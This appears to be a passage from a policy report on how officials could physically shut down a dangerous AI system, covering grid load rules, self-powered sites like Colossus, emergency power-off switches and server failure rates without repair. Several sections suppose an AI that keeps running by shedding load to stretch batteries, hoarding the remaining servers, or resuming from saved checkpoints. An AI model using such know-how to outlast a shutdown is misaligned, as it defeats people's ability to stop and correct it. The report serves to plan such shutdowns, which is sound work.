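The limit depends on more than stored energy. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) explains that, for an early study, engineers searched past records for the hardest moment and chose 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024, when stored energy was moderate but generators had very little room to reduce their output. Hours with less spinning machinery are often easier because they tend to be windy or sunny, and wind and solar plants can reduce their output. The engineers also assumed that none of the lost load would return, which makes their result cautious.

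For projects that submitted their studies from June 2025, ERCOT also requires that no single failure in a project's connection disconnect more than 1,000 megawatts. In June 2026, *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026) described ERCOT's proposal to make 3,200 megawatts a formal planning limit too. If an area exceeded it, ERCOT could look for a transmission upgrade costing less than $200 million, allow new customers less power, or curtail load in real time. Huang expected upgrades to help little in most cases.

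That month, Cheng and Huang's *Interim LL VRT Assessment Update* (2026) identified four groups of large loads in Texas that might each lose more than 3,200 megawatts at once, although none was yet operating above that level. The risk is therefore a forecast, and it depends mostly on sites reaching their planned power use.

### Rules that keep data centers connected

The Texas ride-through rule requires newer data centers to stay connected during brief dips. If voltage falls below 35 percent of normal, a site must stay connected for at least 0.15 seconds, and for longer in shallower dips. After a deep dip, it must be drawing at least 90 percent of its earlier power within two seconds of the voltage recovering. It must also stay connected for as long as the frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz.

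The rule also bans the kind of counting scheme that disconnected data centers in Northern Virginia. If a site's equipment cannot work without one, ERCOT requires the site to tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds. A site that met this standard should have stayed connected in July 2024, when there were six dips in 82 seconds and the longest lasted less than half the 0.15 seconds that a site must tolerate. But the rule exempts sites that were running by November 14, 2025, and many that were well into development, so older sites can still disconnect at the same time.

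NERC has moved more slowly. It published its review of the Virginia event in January 2025 and, that September, an alert recommending that utilities study how large loads behave. Utilities' replies showed that most lacked adequate procedures. In May 2026 NERC issued its most serious kind of alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), which lists seven actions. Utilities had to report their progress by August 3, but they face no penalty for not taking the actions.

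Two of the seven matter for stopping AI. One is for grid operators to set up direct communication with data centers and use it to issue instructions, which suggests that many could not do so before. The other is for planners to find out how fast each site's load can rise and fall, and whether the site trains AI, runs finished models or mines cryptocurrency. Grid engineers want this information because these uses draw power differently, but it would also give utilities a rough record of where AI training happens. The proposal for AI conditions on grid access would have developers disclose this, among other things.

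On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to file binding standards by the end of the year. NERC had first considered registering sites as small as 20 megawatts, but the version that passed its final ballot in October covers sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM sent the commission separate proposals (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM doesn't expect NERC's own ride-through requirements until 2027, so the first standards will do little to solve the Virginia problem.

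### Switching off gigawatts on purpose

Officials could probably cut power to a single dangerous site immediately, because a well-run grid should survive the sudden loss of a gigawatt of demand. Texas now designs new connections around that figure. A shutdown would be harder if the AI ran at many sites and the order covered several gigawatts.

A planned, gradual reduction is much safer than an instant cut. If 5 gigawatts of demand left over ten minutes, the grid would lose about 8 megawatts each second, and power stations could reduce their output to match. Before starting, the grid operator would need to check that those stations could reduce their output far enough. It would then tell the sites when to reduce, watch the voltage, and hold back the next group if anything went wrong. This takes minutes, provided the operator has working contacts at every site and has already agreed the order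 of reductions. The 30-minute curtailment order that Texas imposed on one data center allows ample time for a gradual reduction.

Disconnecting the sites' network cables first might keep the AI from copying itself elsewhere while power was being reduced. But chips with no work draw less electricity, so this would also remove some load suddenly. If a developer used a software kill switch to halt its models everywhere with one command, the grid would likewise lose much of the load it would lose if breakers were opened. A company planning for that command should tell the grid operator in advance.

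The worst order would be to open the utility's breakers at many sites without disabling their backup power. The grid would lose all of their demand at once, and the AI would keep running. Officials could instead have the sites switch to their own generators in stages. Staff could then shut down all the sites at the same moment without disturbing anyone else's supply. This would require willing people at every site, and each transfer would give the AI a little more time.

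## Colossus in Memphis: data centers that make their own power

Most data centers run on the grid and keep generators for emergencies. Some of the newest AI sites generate their own power and use the grid as backup, or have no grid connection at all, so opening the utility's breaker has little or no effect on them. The best-known example is Colossus, a group of data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its Grok models. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and now calls the business SpaceXAI.

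### What powers Colossus

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the filing for its public share sale, uses the name Colossus for the original data center in Memphis and Colossus II for the newer buildings in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line.

xAI got the first site running in 2024, about four months after starting work. The grid could not supply it that quickly, so the company brought in gas generators on trailers. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey of such projects for the data firm Cleanview, estimates that the same site would have had to wait until 2031 for a grid connection in Virginia.

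The first site has since moved back toward the grid. According to a CNBC video report summarized in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026), xAI had planned to run the site off the grid, but the computers' uneven demand for power damaged the turbines. The company then took a larger supply from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, and kept gas units and batteries as backup. This account is second-hand, though it fits other reports of damage.

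Colossus II depends far more on gas. Its main power plant is in Southaven, and the electricity crosses the state line to Memphis. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that by July 2026 the plant had 69 temporary turbines with a combined capacity of about 1,775 megawatts.

Anyone who wants to shut a site down has to know about every source of power on it, but outsiders took months to learn how many turbines there were at Colossus II. The company had acknowledged 27. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* counted 59 from emails between state regulators and the company's consultants, including two whose location the reporters could not determine. State regulators later counted 69.

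Electrek (2026) reports that xAI also spent $506 million with Tesla in 2025, mostly on Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers. Thomas estimates that xAI is aiming for about a gigawatt of them at Colossus.

The batteries' main job is to smooth the power supply. When a company trains a model, hundreds of thousands of chips work and pause together, so demand can rise or fall sharply within a fraction of a second. Batteries can follow these swings, but gas turbines can't because they are heavy spinning machines. Malik (2026), in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, cites an unnamed person who said that turbines at Colossus had developed cracks and that the batteries were there partly to reduce the strain. SpaceX did not respond to her questions. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but other people told Malik about broken cranks on gas engines at data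 centers and cracked turbines at smaller sites in Britain.

On a large grid, hundreds of power stations share these swings. A site that makes its own power has to absorb them with its own machines, so leaving the grid makes it more dependent on batteries, spare parts and mechanics.

### The fight over the turbines' permits

Mississippi's environmental regulator considered the turbines "mobile" because they sat on trailers, so it let them run for up to a year without air permits. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, arguing that the company was running a power plant without the required permits.

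In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that shutting down the power source for Colossus II would threaten national security, Gaffney reports. A Pentagon official swore that Grok was one of only four commercial frontier models able to support national security work.

On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to let it end the suit, finding nothing in the act that would allow it to end a citizen's suit by itself (IBTimes UK, *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*). On October 30 she also rejected the company's request for dismissal and held that the turbines are not mobile sources (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*). The federal government asked on November 30 for permission to appeal (Setty 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution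 Suit*).

None of this has shut down any turbines. The NAACP has asked for a preliminary injunction, an early court order that could shut them down, but the judge had not ruled on the request when she issued her October opinion. The state regulator says the opinion does not bind it because it is not a party to the case, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*.

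The company is removing the temporary turbines on a schedule it agreed with the state. Removal began in August and should end by July 2027. Some units may run up to five months past their original deadline, according to Rozier (2026) in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. A permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines, which has an air permit, will replace them. The company may therefore have a fully permitted plant before the courts decide whether the temporary one was legal.

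Fines are unlikely to stop a site like this either. In a separate dispute, Mississippi accuses the company of starting to build in Southaven without water permits, and the company has told investors that the penalties could reach $6.1 million. Thomas estimates that an AI data center earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a gigawatt site would earn $6.1 million in about five hours.

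The dispute also bears on who would be willing to order a shutdown. The federal government is the most obvious authority to act against a dangerous AI system, but it argued in court for keeping one company's power on, partly because it uses that company's AI. It might argue differently if Grok were the threat, but officials would still have to weigh losing a system the military relies on, and the company's lawyers could cite the government's own filings against it. Other companies depend on the site too. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026) reports that in May SpaceXAI agreed to provide Anthropic, a competitor, with 300 megawatts of computing capacity at the first Colossus site.

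### How many sites make their own power

Companies have announced many such sites, but very few are operating. Thomas identifies 59 US data centers with plans for behind-the-meter generation. Together they total about 90 gigawatts, more than a quarter of all planned US data center capacity. Only four of them, with about 2 gigawatts, were producing power in mid-2026, and Colossus accounted for three-quarters of that.

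| Status of the power plant, mid-2026 | Projects | Megawatts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53,291 | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 | 36% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 | 2.2% |

The 90 gigawatts is what companies have proposed, and a forecast of what they will build would be much lower. The total also depends on the counting rules. Joule, a developer in Utah, has ordered 4 gigawatts of generators but wants 12 by 2032, so a tracker can count the same campus as 4 or 12. "Under construction" can also mean two things. Thomas gives about 1.1 gigawatts for power plants that are being built, and 7.8 gigawatts for data centers where crews have started work on the site but may not have installed any generators.

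The amount of on-site power that will be running soon matters most for shutdowns. Thomas expects around 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 a year later. The low end assumes that permits delay many projects. Even 5 gigawatts would make self-powered sites important, since one gigawatt is enough to train a leading model.

Developers generate their own power mainly because a grid connection can take years. Thomas suggests that Texas Senate Bill 6 may also have encouraged them to do so in Texas.

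### Shutting down every source

Computers at a site with several power supplies can keep running unless people disconnect the site from the grid, stop the on-site generation, and drain or disconnect the storage. An order to switch to backup generation, like the one in Senate Bill 6, covers only the grid connection.

A battery's rating in megawatts measures how much power it can supply at once, and its rating in megawatt-hours measures how much energy it holds. At Bowling Green, Ohio, the energy company Williams is building a 350-megawatt gas plant for a Meta data center, with batteries rated at 339 megawatts and 678 megawatt-hours. If the gas stopped while the batteries were full, they could power almost the whole site for two hours. An operator who uses batteries to smooth power swings would normally keep them partly empty, so they would run out sooner.

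But the site does not have to run at full power. If the operator, or an AI with control over the machines, switched off nine-tenths of the computers, the load would fall to 35 megawatts and the same batteries would last about 19 hours. Thousands of chips would still be running. Any estimate of how long a site can survive therefore depends on how many of its computers the operator or the AI chooses to keep on.

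Generators can also restart after being shut off. Thomas notes that some of the Caterpillar engines now going into AI sites start in under 10 seconds without outside power. If technicians only pressed "stop", the engines might soon start again, especially if automatic controls detected a power failure. To prevent this, the technicians would have to close the fuel valves and lock the breakers open, as they already do before repairing such machines.

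A shutdown doesn't erase the model either. Training programs regularly save their progress so they can resume after a fault, which is one reason companies accept less reliable power for training. Whoever restores the power could continue from the last save, so officials would need to keep control of the building afterward.

### How long four kinds of site can run

The table compares sites running at full load when their outside supply ends. For gas sites, that supply includes the pipeline and any grid connection.

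| Kind of site | Who controls each source | Running time at full load |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with diesel backup | The utility controls the grid connection; the site's owner controls the batteries and generators; fuel companies refill the tanks | Minutes on batteries, then usually half a day to three days on stored diesel |
| Grid plus on-site gas | The utility controls the grid connection; the pipeline company controls the gas; the owner or a power contractor controls the turbines and batteries | Indefinite if only the grid is lost; about two hours or less on batteries if the gas stops too |
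| Islanded gas | The pipeline company controls the gas; the owner or a power contractor controls everything else | About two hours or less on batteries |
| On-site nuclear, or solar with batteries | The owner or plant operator controls everything; nuclear regulators can order a reactor to close | Up to about two years between refuelings for a reactor; indefinite for solar, with less power at night |

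The diesel times are typical of the industry. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, asks for at least 12 hours of fuel, and many owners store more. Diesel generators burn roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site would need about 168,000 gallons a day, or some 20 tanker trucks. If drivers refused to deliver it, the site would stop within days, though a site that cut its load to a tenth could make three days of fuel last a month.

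The battery times for gas sites come from Bowling Green, which has a lot of storage. Joule plans 1.1 gigawatt-hours of batteries in Utah, enough to run its first 1.4 gigawatts for about 47 minutes. If Joule built all 4 gigawatts it has ordered without adding storage, the batteries would last about a quarter of an hour. These figures exclude any diesel or liquefied gas that a site might store as a second fuel.

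An islanded gas site can be easier to stop from outside than an ordinary data center with full diesel tanks. The electric utility can't cut its power, but the site usually depends on a single continuous supply of gas, which it can't store in quantity. A site with both a grid connection and its own gas plant is harder to stop, because the utility and the gas supplier have to act together.

Nuclear or solar power would make it almost impossible to stop a data center by cutting off its fuel, but few data centers are close to running on either without the grid. Fermi America has announced four large reactors in Texas, which Thomas judges to be years away from getting permits. Conventional US reactors also depend on the grid, because their safety systems rely on outside power and their licenses normally require them to shut down if that power isn't restored. Designers of some smaller reactors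 want to remove this dependence.

A solar site would need 1,400 megawatt-hours of storage to run 100 megawatts through 14 hours of darkness, about twice what Bowling Green will have. It would also need roughly 400 megawatts of panels to generate enough energy over the whole day. Such a site would be impossible to hide, but it would use no fuel that officials could cut off, so they would have to disconnect the panels and batteries on site.

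### Gas, permits and mechanics

New Mexico has already held up a large AI site by blocking its fuel supply. The site, Project Jupiter, is part of Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI and its partners, and is planned to have 2.45 gigawatts of on-site generation. Thomas reports that earlier in 2026 the state blocked a planned gas pipeline that would have supplied the site. Based on satellite images, he expects the project to miss its 2027 target.

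Local people opposed the pollution from the gas turbines and diesel generators planned for Jupiter, so in April the developers said they would use fuel cells instead. Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it and emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide than turbines, which makes an air permit easier to get. But they still need gas, and by giving up the diesel generators, the developers also gave up a fuel that trucks could have delivered.

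Like the Texas permit pause, the block only delayed a site that was not yet running. To cut off an operating site, a pipeline company would need grounds in its contract or an order from a court or regulator, and the law on this is as untested as it is for cutting electricity. The physical step is simpler, since a technician can close a valve outside the data center's fence. If the line also serves homes or a hospital, the technician has to be able to shut off only the data center's branch.

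Air permits can also delay a site before it opens. In New Jersey, the computing company Nebius is struggling to get a permit for a 400-megawatt gas plant, and seven of the nine batches of computing power it owes Microsoft depend on that plant. But permits will constrain AI only where states want them to, and some states have made approval easier. Ohio now approves behind-the-meter plants within 45 days and requires no public notice or hearing. Even New Mexico has been inconsistent, since the county where Jupiter is being built approved $165 billion in bonds for it.

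Outsiders have influence over sites that are already running because those sites need parts and repairs. Thomas finds that five manufacturers supply 94 percent of the on-site generating equipment he could identify, with Caterpillar and GE Vernova supplying about a third each. Waits for some new turbines extend beyond 2029, so a site could not easily replace a supplier that refused to deal with it. Malik reports that some sites have had to replace batteries within months or even weeks because the strain wore them out.

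Withholding repairs works slowly, however, because developers spread their generation over many small machines. Stargate's Frontier campus in Texas will have 620 gas engines, and a Meta site in El Paso will have 813 generators. Suppose that a campus has 100 engines and needs 80 of them to run everything, and that each runs for an average of 1,000 hours before it fails and needs a mechanic. These numbers are invented. If failures are random, the share still working after t hours is

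e^(−t/1000)

With no repairs, the campus would drop below 80 working engines after about nine days, below 50 after 29 days, and below 10 after about 96 days. Refusing to repair the power plant would steadily reduce an AI system's computing power, but too slowly to be a good response to an emergency. Computing hardware also fails, and people have to replace it.

Contractors who run these power plants can act faster. Williams is building power plants for Meta, and VoltaGrid supplies gas generators to several AI sites. When separate companies run the turbines and the computers, officials can also ask the turbine company, whose staff have access to the turbines, to stop them. This helps less if the contractor supervises its engines remotely or if its contract forbids stopping them without the customer's consent.

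### The emergency power-off switch

An emergency power-off switch inside the building can stop the computers no matter where their power comes from. It is usually a large red button near the door of a computer room. Pressing it opens breakers that cut power to the whole room, including power from the UPS.

Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, the model code that most US states adopt in some form, covers these switches. It allows more relaxed wiring rules for computer rooms, for example for cables under a raised floor, if owners meet several conditions. One condition is a means of disconnecting all the computers in the room and its dedicated ventilation. Staff and firefighters must be able to reach the controls in a fire. The code also requires a way to disconnect the UPS, including its batteries.

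Owners can lawfully omit the button by wiring the room under the code's ordinary rules instead of Article 645, or by claiming an exception for critical operations. The exception requires an approved procedure for removing power, smoke detection, suitable fire suppression, and qualified people who are always available to guide firefighters.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers the same subject in its catalog of security controls for federal computer systems. Under control PE-10, organizations should be able to shut off power in an emergency, with switches that authorized staff can reach and that are protected from unauthorized use. NIST recommends the control for systems whose failure would do moderate or serious harm. A private AI company would normally have to follow it only when running systems for the government.

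Many operators avoid these switches because people press them by accident much more often than an emergency requires them. Visitors have mistaken the button for a door release, and workers have knocked it while moving equipment. One press can stop thousands of machines, and Malik reports estimates of lost revenue ranging from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars per minute. Owners who install a button often cover it or require two separate actions to trigger it.

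The switch has few technical weaknesses as a way of stopping AI. It cuts power on the last stretch of wiring before the racks, so generators and batteries upstream cannot keep them running, and it needs no network. But each switch usually covers a single room, and a gigawatt campus has many rooms. The staff would have to press all the switches at about the same time, or the AI could continue in the remaining halls. Firefighters have the authority to cut power because of a fire, but an employee who did so because of a model's behavior, without the company's permission, would risk being fired.

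Operators who claim the code's exception must keep a shutdown procedure and have someone available who can explain it, so they already have part of what an AI emergency would require. A company could add AI incidents to that procedure, name the people who may start it without further approval, and rehearse it one hall at a time during scheduled maintenance.

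## Meta's training clusters: how long computers run without repair

AI servers break down often, just as generators do. If technicians stopped replacing broken parts, a data center would lose machines month by month, even if nobody could reach its breakers to cut the power. How fast it shrank would depend on how often the hardware fails and how many of those failures need a person to fix them. Meta has published three detailed failure records since 2024, which are much better evidence on the first question than on the second.

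### Three failure records

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to update firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions, more than any other problem. Meta's table gives this as 30.1 percent of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35 percent. The counts add up to 419, so the percentage is probably wrong.

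People had to intervene significantly only three times in those 54 days. Software handled everything else, and the job spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training. The three interventions measure how often the job needed significant human help to recover, not how many repairs were made. Once the software has restarted a job on healthy servers, technicians can deal with the broken ones later.

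The second record covers two clusters that Meta's researchers share, one with about 16,000 GPUs and one with about 8,000. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 11 months of data and 4 million jobs, which used from one GPU to more than 4,000. Software checked the health of every server every five minutes and removed any that failed a serious check.

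The failure rate is the number of failures that could be traced to the infrastructure in jobs using more than 128 GPUs, divided by the number of server-days (one server running for one day). The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller one 2.34. Staff also replaced GPUs about three times as often in the larger cluster, perhaps because its work strained them more.

The rates varied widely around these averages. In the larger cluster, the rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 over the year, partly because of a driver bug and a batch of bad network links on a few servers. The researchers also found 40 "lemon" servers that kept failing. In the larger cluster, lemons made up 1.2 percent of the servers but affected 13 percent of daily jobs. Removing them cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14 percent to 4 percent.

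The newest record is in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). A recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware again caused 78 percent of them. Of the 678 interruptions in the paper's table, 155 came from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with each GPU, and 122 came from devices on the server's internal data links, such as storage drives. Faults in the GPUs' computing circuits, previously the top cause, had fallen to fourth because Meta fixed particular problems and quickly isolated malfunctioning GPUs.

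Failures become more frequent as a job grows. If each server fails r times a day and a job needs N servers, the average time between failures is

1 / (N × r)

At 0.0065 failures per server per day, 2,048 servers would average one failure every 1.8 hours. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Their rate of 2.3 failures per 1,000 server-days would give one about every 50 minutes, assuming eight GPUs per server, so either the largest jobs fail more often per server or the two figures count different things.

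### Interruptions, resets and broken parts

People often confuse three events: a job interruption, in which the program stops; a fault that a restart clears without anyone touching the machine; and a broken part that somebody has to replace. A broken part usually interrupts a job, but many interruptions involve no broken part.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the Korean company Lablup, covers a cluster of 504 GPUs and sorts the error codes that GPUs report by their remedy. Some memory errors need only a restart of the program, an error in the links between GPUs needs a reset of the GPU, and a GPU that disappears from its server needs a reboot of the server. Software can carry out all three remedies. The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, and three of its 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job.

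*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) gives the best figures on faults that need physical repair. The most frequent fault in IBM's cluster was a slow data link inside a server, which a reset fixed at least 95 percent of the time. Server crashes were more serious. Their main cause was failure of the board that holds the GPUs, and in most such cases the vendor had to fix or replace the machine. Over two years, an average of about 2 percent of servers crashed each month, and as many as 5 percent in the worst case.

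The table converts these records to the same unit. The Llama 3, Lablup and IBM rates are calculated from the published counts.

| Record | GPUs | What it counts | Per 1,000 server-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | Unexpected interruptions of one job | 3.8 |
| Meta's larger research cluster | about 16,000 | Infrastructure failures of jobs on more than 128 GPUs | 6.5 |
| Meta's smaller research cluster | about 8,000 | The same | 2.3 |
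| Meta's recurring job | about 32,000 | Interruptions of one job | 2.3 |
| Lablup | 504 | Failures of all kinds | 4.9 |
| IBM | thousands | Server crashes | 0.7 on average, 1.6 at worst |

Confusing these events leads to absurd results. If every failure in Meta's larger research cluster had destroyed a server and nobody had replaced it, only 9 percent of the servers would have been left after a year. IBM's crash rate is a much better guide to how often servers need repair, though some crashed servers will come back after a reboot.

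### Why one fault can stop thousands of machines

When a large model is trained, each GPU handles a share of the work, and the GPUs have to combine their results after every step before any of them can start the next. A step takes about 20 seconds in Meta's largest jobs. If one GPU stops working, the rest sit idle until the whole job restarts from its last saved copy, with a spare server in place of the failed one.

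At 100,000 GPUs, this restart took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that leaves 8 minutes for useful training, or 44 percent of the time. Salpekar and colleagues therefore split the job into several replicas of a few thousand GPUs each, which train on different data and regularly share what they have learned. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the others keep training. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this shortened the pause to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80 percent.

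A cluster that answers users' requests is less fragile because it runs many separate copies of a finished model. If one copy fails, software can send its requests to the others, and the cluster loses only some capacity.

But each copy of a large model may need dozens of chips, and one bad chip can halt that copy. In *ReviveMoE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy at Huawei with a copy of the DeepSeek V3 model on 80 chips. Restarting the copy took 83.1 seconds, while their software could drop the failed chip and resume in 10.2 seconds. The model consists partly of many small networks called experts, and losing one in 32 of them barely reduced its accuracy.

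### How many servers would be left

Li and colleagues cite IBM's figures as a hardware failure rate of 2 to 5 percent of servers a month. Suppose that every one of these failures needed a technician and that none came. If a share p of the working servers fails each month, the share left after t months is

(1 − p)^t

| Time without repairs | Left at 2% a month | Left at 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 89% | 74% |
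| 12 months | 78% | 54% |
| 24 months | 62% | 29% |
| 36 months | 48% | 16% |

Half the servers would be out of service after about 34 months at 2 percent a month, or 14 months at 5 percent. This is a pessimistic bound on how many servers would survive, because many faults clear without repair, some crashes would hit the same lemons again, and the 5 percent column assumes that IBM's worst case lasts for years. But the formula also assumes that servers don't fail more often as they age, and IBM's crash figure leaves out faults that damage a GPU without bringing down the server.

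Large training jobs would stall or slow down well before half the servers had failed. IBM keeps about 10 percent of its servers as spares so that it can always restart a job at full size. Without repairs, those spares would run out after about five months if 2 percent of servers failed each month, or two months at 5 percent. In *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), a simulator for AI clusters, a job that runs out of spares stalls until servers come back from repair. The owner could restart it on fewer servers, but training would be slower.

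A finished model could keep running for much longer. By the same formula, a site with 100,000 chips that lost 5 percent a month would still have about 200 working after ten years, enough for two copies of the model in Huawei's test. No real site would last that long without maintenance, but server failures alone would take years to stop a system that needs only a few dozen chips.

### What else would break

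The building's equipment would probably fail before the servers. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's newest record, but people were maintaining it. Without maintenance, pumps would eventually leak, filters would clog and cooling water would go untreated. AI servers give off so much heat that they slow down or switch themselves off within minutes of losing cooling. Even the ordinary midday rise in air temperature changed the speed of Llama 3's training by 1 to 2 percent.

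A cooling failure can take out every server in a hall at once. Suppose that each hall's cooling breaks down at random and runs for one year on average before it needs a mechanic. The one-year figure is invented for illustration. After a year without repairs, about 37 percent of the halls would still have cooling. If 78 percent of the servers in those halls still worked, about 29 percent of all servers would be running.

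Power equipment and the network can also fail. The batteries in an uninterruptible power supply wear out within years, and a breaker that trips because of a real fault may need an electrician before anyone can safely close it. Sites that make their own power also have turbines or engines to maintain. Software can route data around a failed network switch, but only while enough other switches work. A site running on stored diesel could run out of fuel before any of these failures occur.

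### Who repairs the servers now

A data center's own staff do only part of the repair work. At IBM, the operations team replaced ordinary memory modules, which got a server back relatively quickly, while the vendor handled most failures of GPU boards and of the links between GPUs. Kokolis and colleagues also describe permanent hardware faults as ones a vendor has to repair. At another cluster, with roughly 2,000 AI chips, repair times in 2025 depended mainly on when outside companies could service the chips, according to *SIGMA* (2025). An outside company can therefore delay repairs even if the data center's staff want to keep every machine running.

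Operators rarely publish how many technicians they employ per megawatt, but the failure rates allow a rough estimate. A site with 100,000 GPUs has about 12,500 servers, so at IBM's rates between 250 and 625 would crash each month. If each repair took a technician four hours, which is a guess, the work would occupy about 6 to 16 people full time. A site that size might draw 150 megawatts, or about 10 to 25 megawatts per technician. The estimate leaves out electricians, cooling mechanics and guards, as well as the vendor's own repair shop.

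Such a small group could easily agree to stop work. But an owner would need only a few people to replace them, and a few robots could do the same number of repairs.

People also diagnose faults that software can't. In the 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from incorrect calculations, some of which produced no error message. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and finding the cause took between several hours and several days. AI systems may take over much of this work before they take over physical repairs, because they can read logs and run tests without handling hardware.

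### Software, sealed cabinets and robots

Most of the progress in 2025 and 2026 has been in software that keeps a job running despite broken hardware. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, kept a job on 9,600 GPUs doing useful work 97 percent of the time over three months, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). In *MCCL* (2026), Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues present software that detects when a network link slows down, finds a better route for the data and switches to it without stopping the training. They tested it on eight GPUs and simulated larger clusters, so it is still unproven at full scale.

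Other researchers want to act before a fault interrupts work. The Falcon system in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) looks for signs that a GPU is about to fail, so that operators can move its work elsewhere and then inspect or replace it. A site with no technicians might avoid interruptions this way, but it would still lose the use of the suspect GPU.

Automatic recovery also works less well than Meta's figures suggest. On Lablup's cluster, software that kept retrying failed jobs succeeded in only 4 of 12 cases (33 percent), though manual recovery worked only 12.5 percent of the time. Some faults recur on every attempt until somebody fixes the cause.

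Software like this makes the site's decline smoother and harder to notice from outside, because users see no outages while the spares last. But it doesn't return broken servers to service, so the number of working servers still shrinks. That would change only if hardware failed less often or machines did the repairs.

A sealed cabinet can make hardware fail less often by keeping out dust, moisture and people who might knock cables loose. Between 2018 and 2020, Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed, nitrogen-filled cylinder on the seabed off Scotland. It reported that they failed at about one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land. This is good evidence that a data center can run for two years without a technician, but these servers did ordinary computing and weren't packed with hot AI chips. Microsoft has since ended the project.

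Designers of orbital data centers have to plan for robots because technicians can't easily visit. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) makes robotic servicing the normal method, with hardware in standard cartridges that a machine can pull out and replace. It cautiously estimates 323 to 349 standard service operations per megawatt each year, and about three to four tonnes of replacement hardware.

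The same design shows how far off this is. Its list of what engineers still need to develop includes repair machines with a proven reliability record and robots that can rescue other robots. The design also leaves room for a crewed spacecraft to dock, and at gigawatt scale it relies on human technical staff. Robots on the ground would have an easier job, because they would have gravity and someone could come if they got stuck. But most of today's servers were built for human hands, and swapping a GPU board means handling heavy parts, delicate connectors and often cooling hoses.

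Newer hardware may suit robots better. Kokolis and colleagues expect systems such as Nvidia's GB200 to make the unit of repair a whole rack instead of a single server. A machine that rolled out a faulty rack and connected a new one would need less dexterity than one that repaired servers, but people would still have to fix the faulty rack elsewhere. Whether machines could also do that work and make the parts is a question about entire supply chains.

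### Withholding repairs to stop an AI

Withholding repairs is close to useless as an emergency measure. In the first week, a site would lose about 0.5 percent of its servers at IBM's average rate, or 1.2 percent at the worst rate, which would hardly affect a system that was breaking into banks.

It is also hard to target at the dangerous program, because servers fail regardless of which program they are running. An owner, or an AI that controlled how the site assigns its work, could protect that program by giving it the remaining machines and cutting off other customers first. The public would then bear most of the harm while the AI kept running.

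The main advantage of withholding parts and repairs is that it can affect sites that are hard to switch off from outside, such as those abroad or those that generate their own power. These sites still depend on a few manufacturers for GPUs and often for skilled repairs, and a vendor can stop sending parts and engineers without going near the building. Like a gas supplier, the vendor would need legal grounds. Export controls already give some governments a way to block shipments of advanced chips.

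A vendor's refusal works best if the site's own technicians also refuse. If they stay, they can combine good parts from broken servers, such as one with a dead GPU board and another with dead memory, to make one that works. If the technicians leave but parts keep arriving, the owner can try to hire others. A site with neither technicians nor new parts would decline at roughly the rates in the table above.

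An owner who expected a boycott could prepare by buying extra servers. If 2 percent of servers were lost each month, keeping a job at full size for a year without repairs would take about 27 percent more servers than the job uses, or 85 percent more if the monthly loss were 5 percent. For a job on 100,000 GPUs, that means 27,000 to 85,000 extra GPUs, an order large enough for the manufacturer to ask what they were for.

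## Ukraine, December 2015: running infrastructure by hand, and how the ability decays

Cutting an AI system's power can stop it in minutes, and withholding repairs takes months, but officials will hesitate to do either if nobody can take over its work. A city whose water pumps are controlled by an AI can disconnect it only if people can run the pumps. This is called manual fallback, which means running a system by hand, on site, after its automatic or remote control has failed or people have stopped trusting it.

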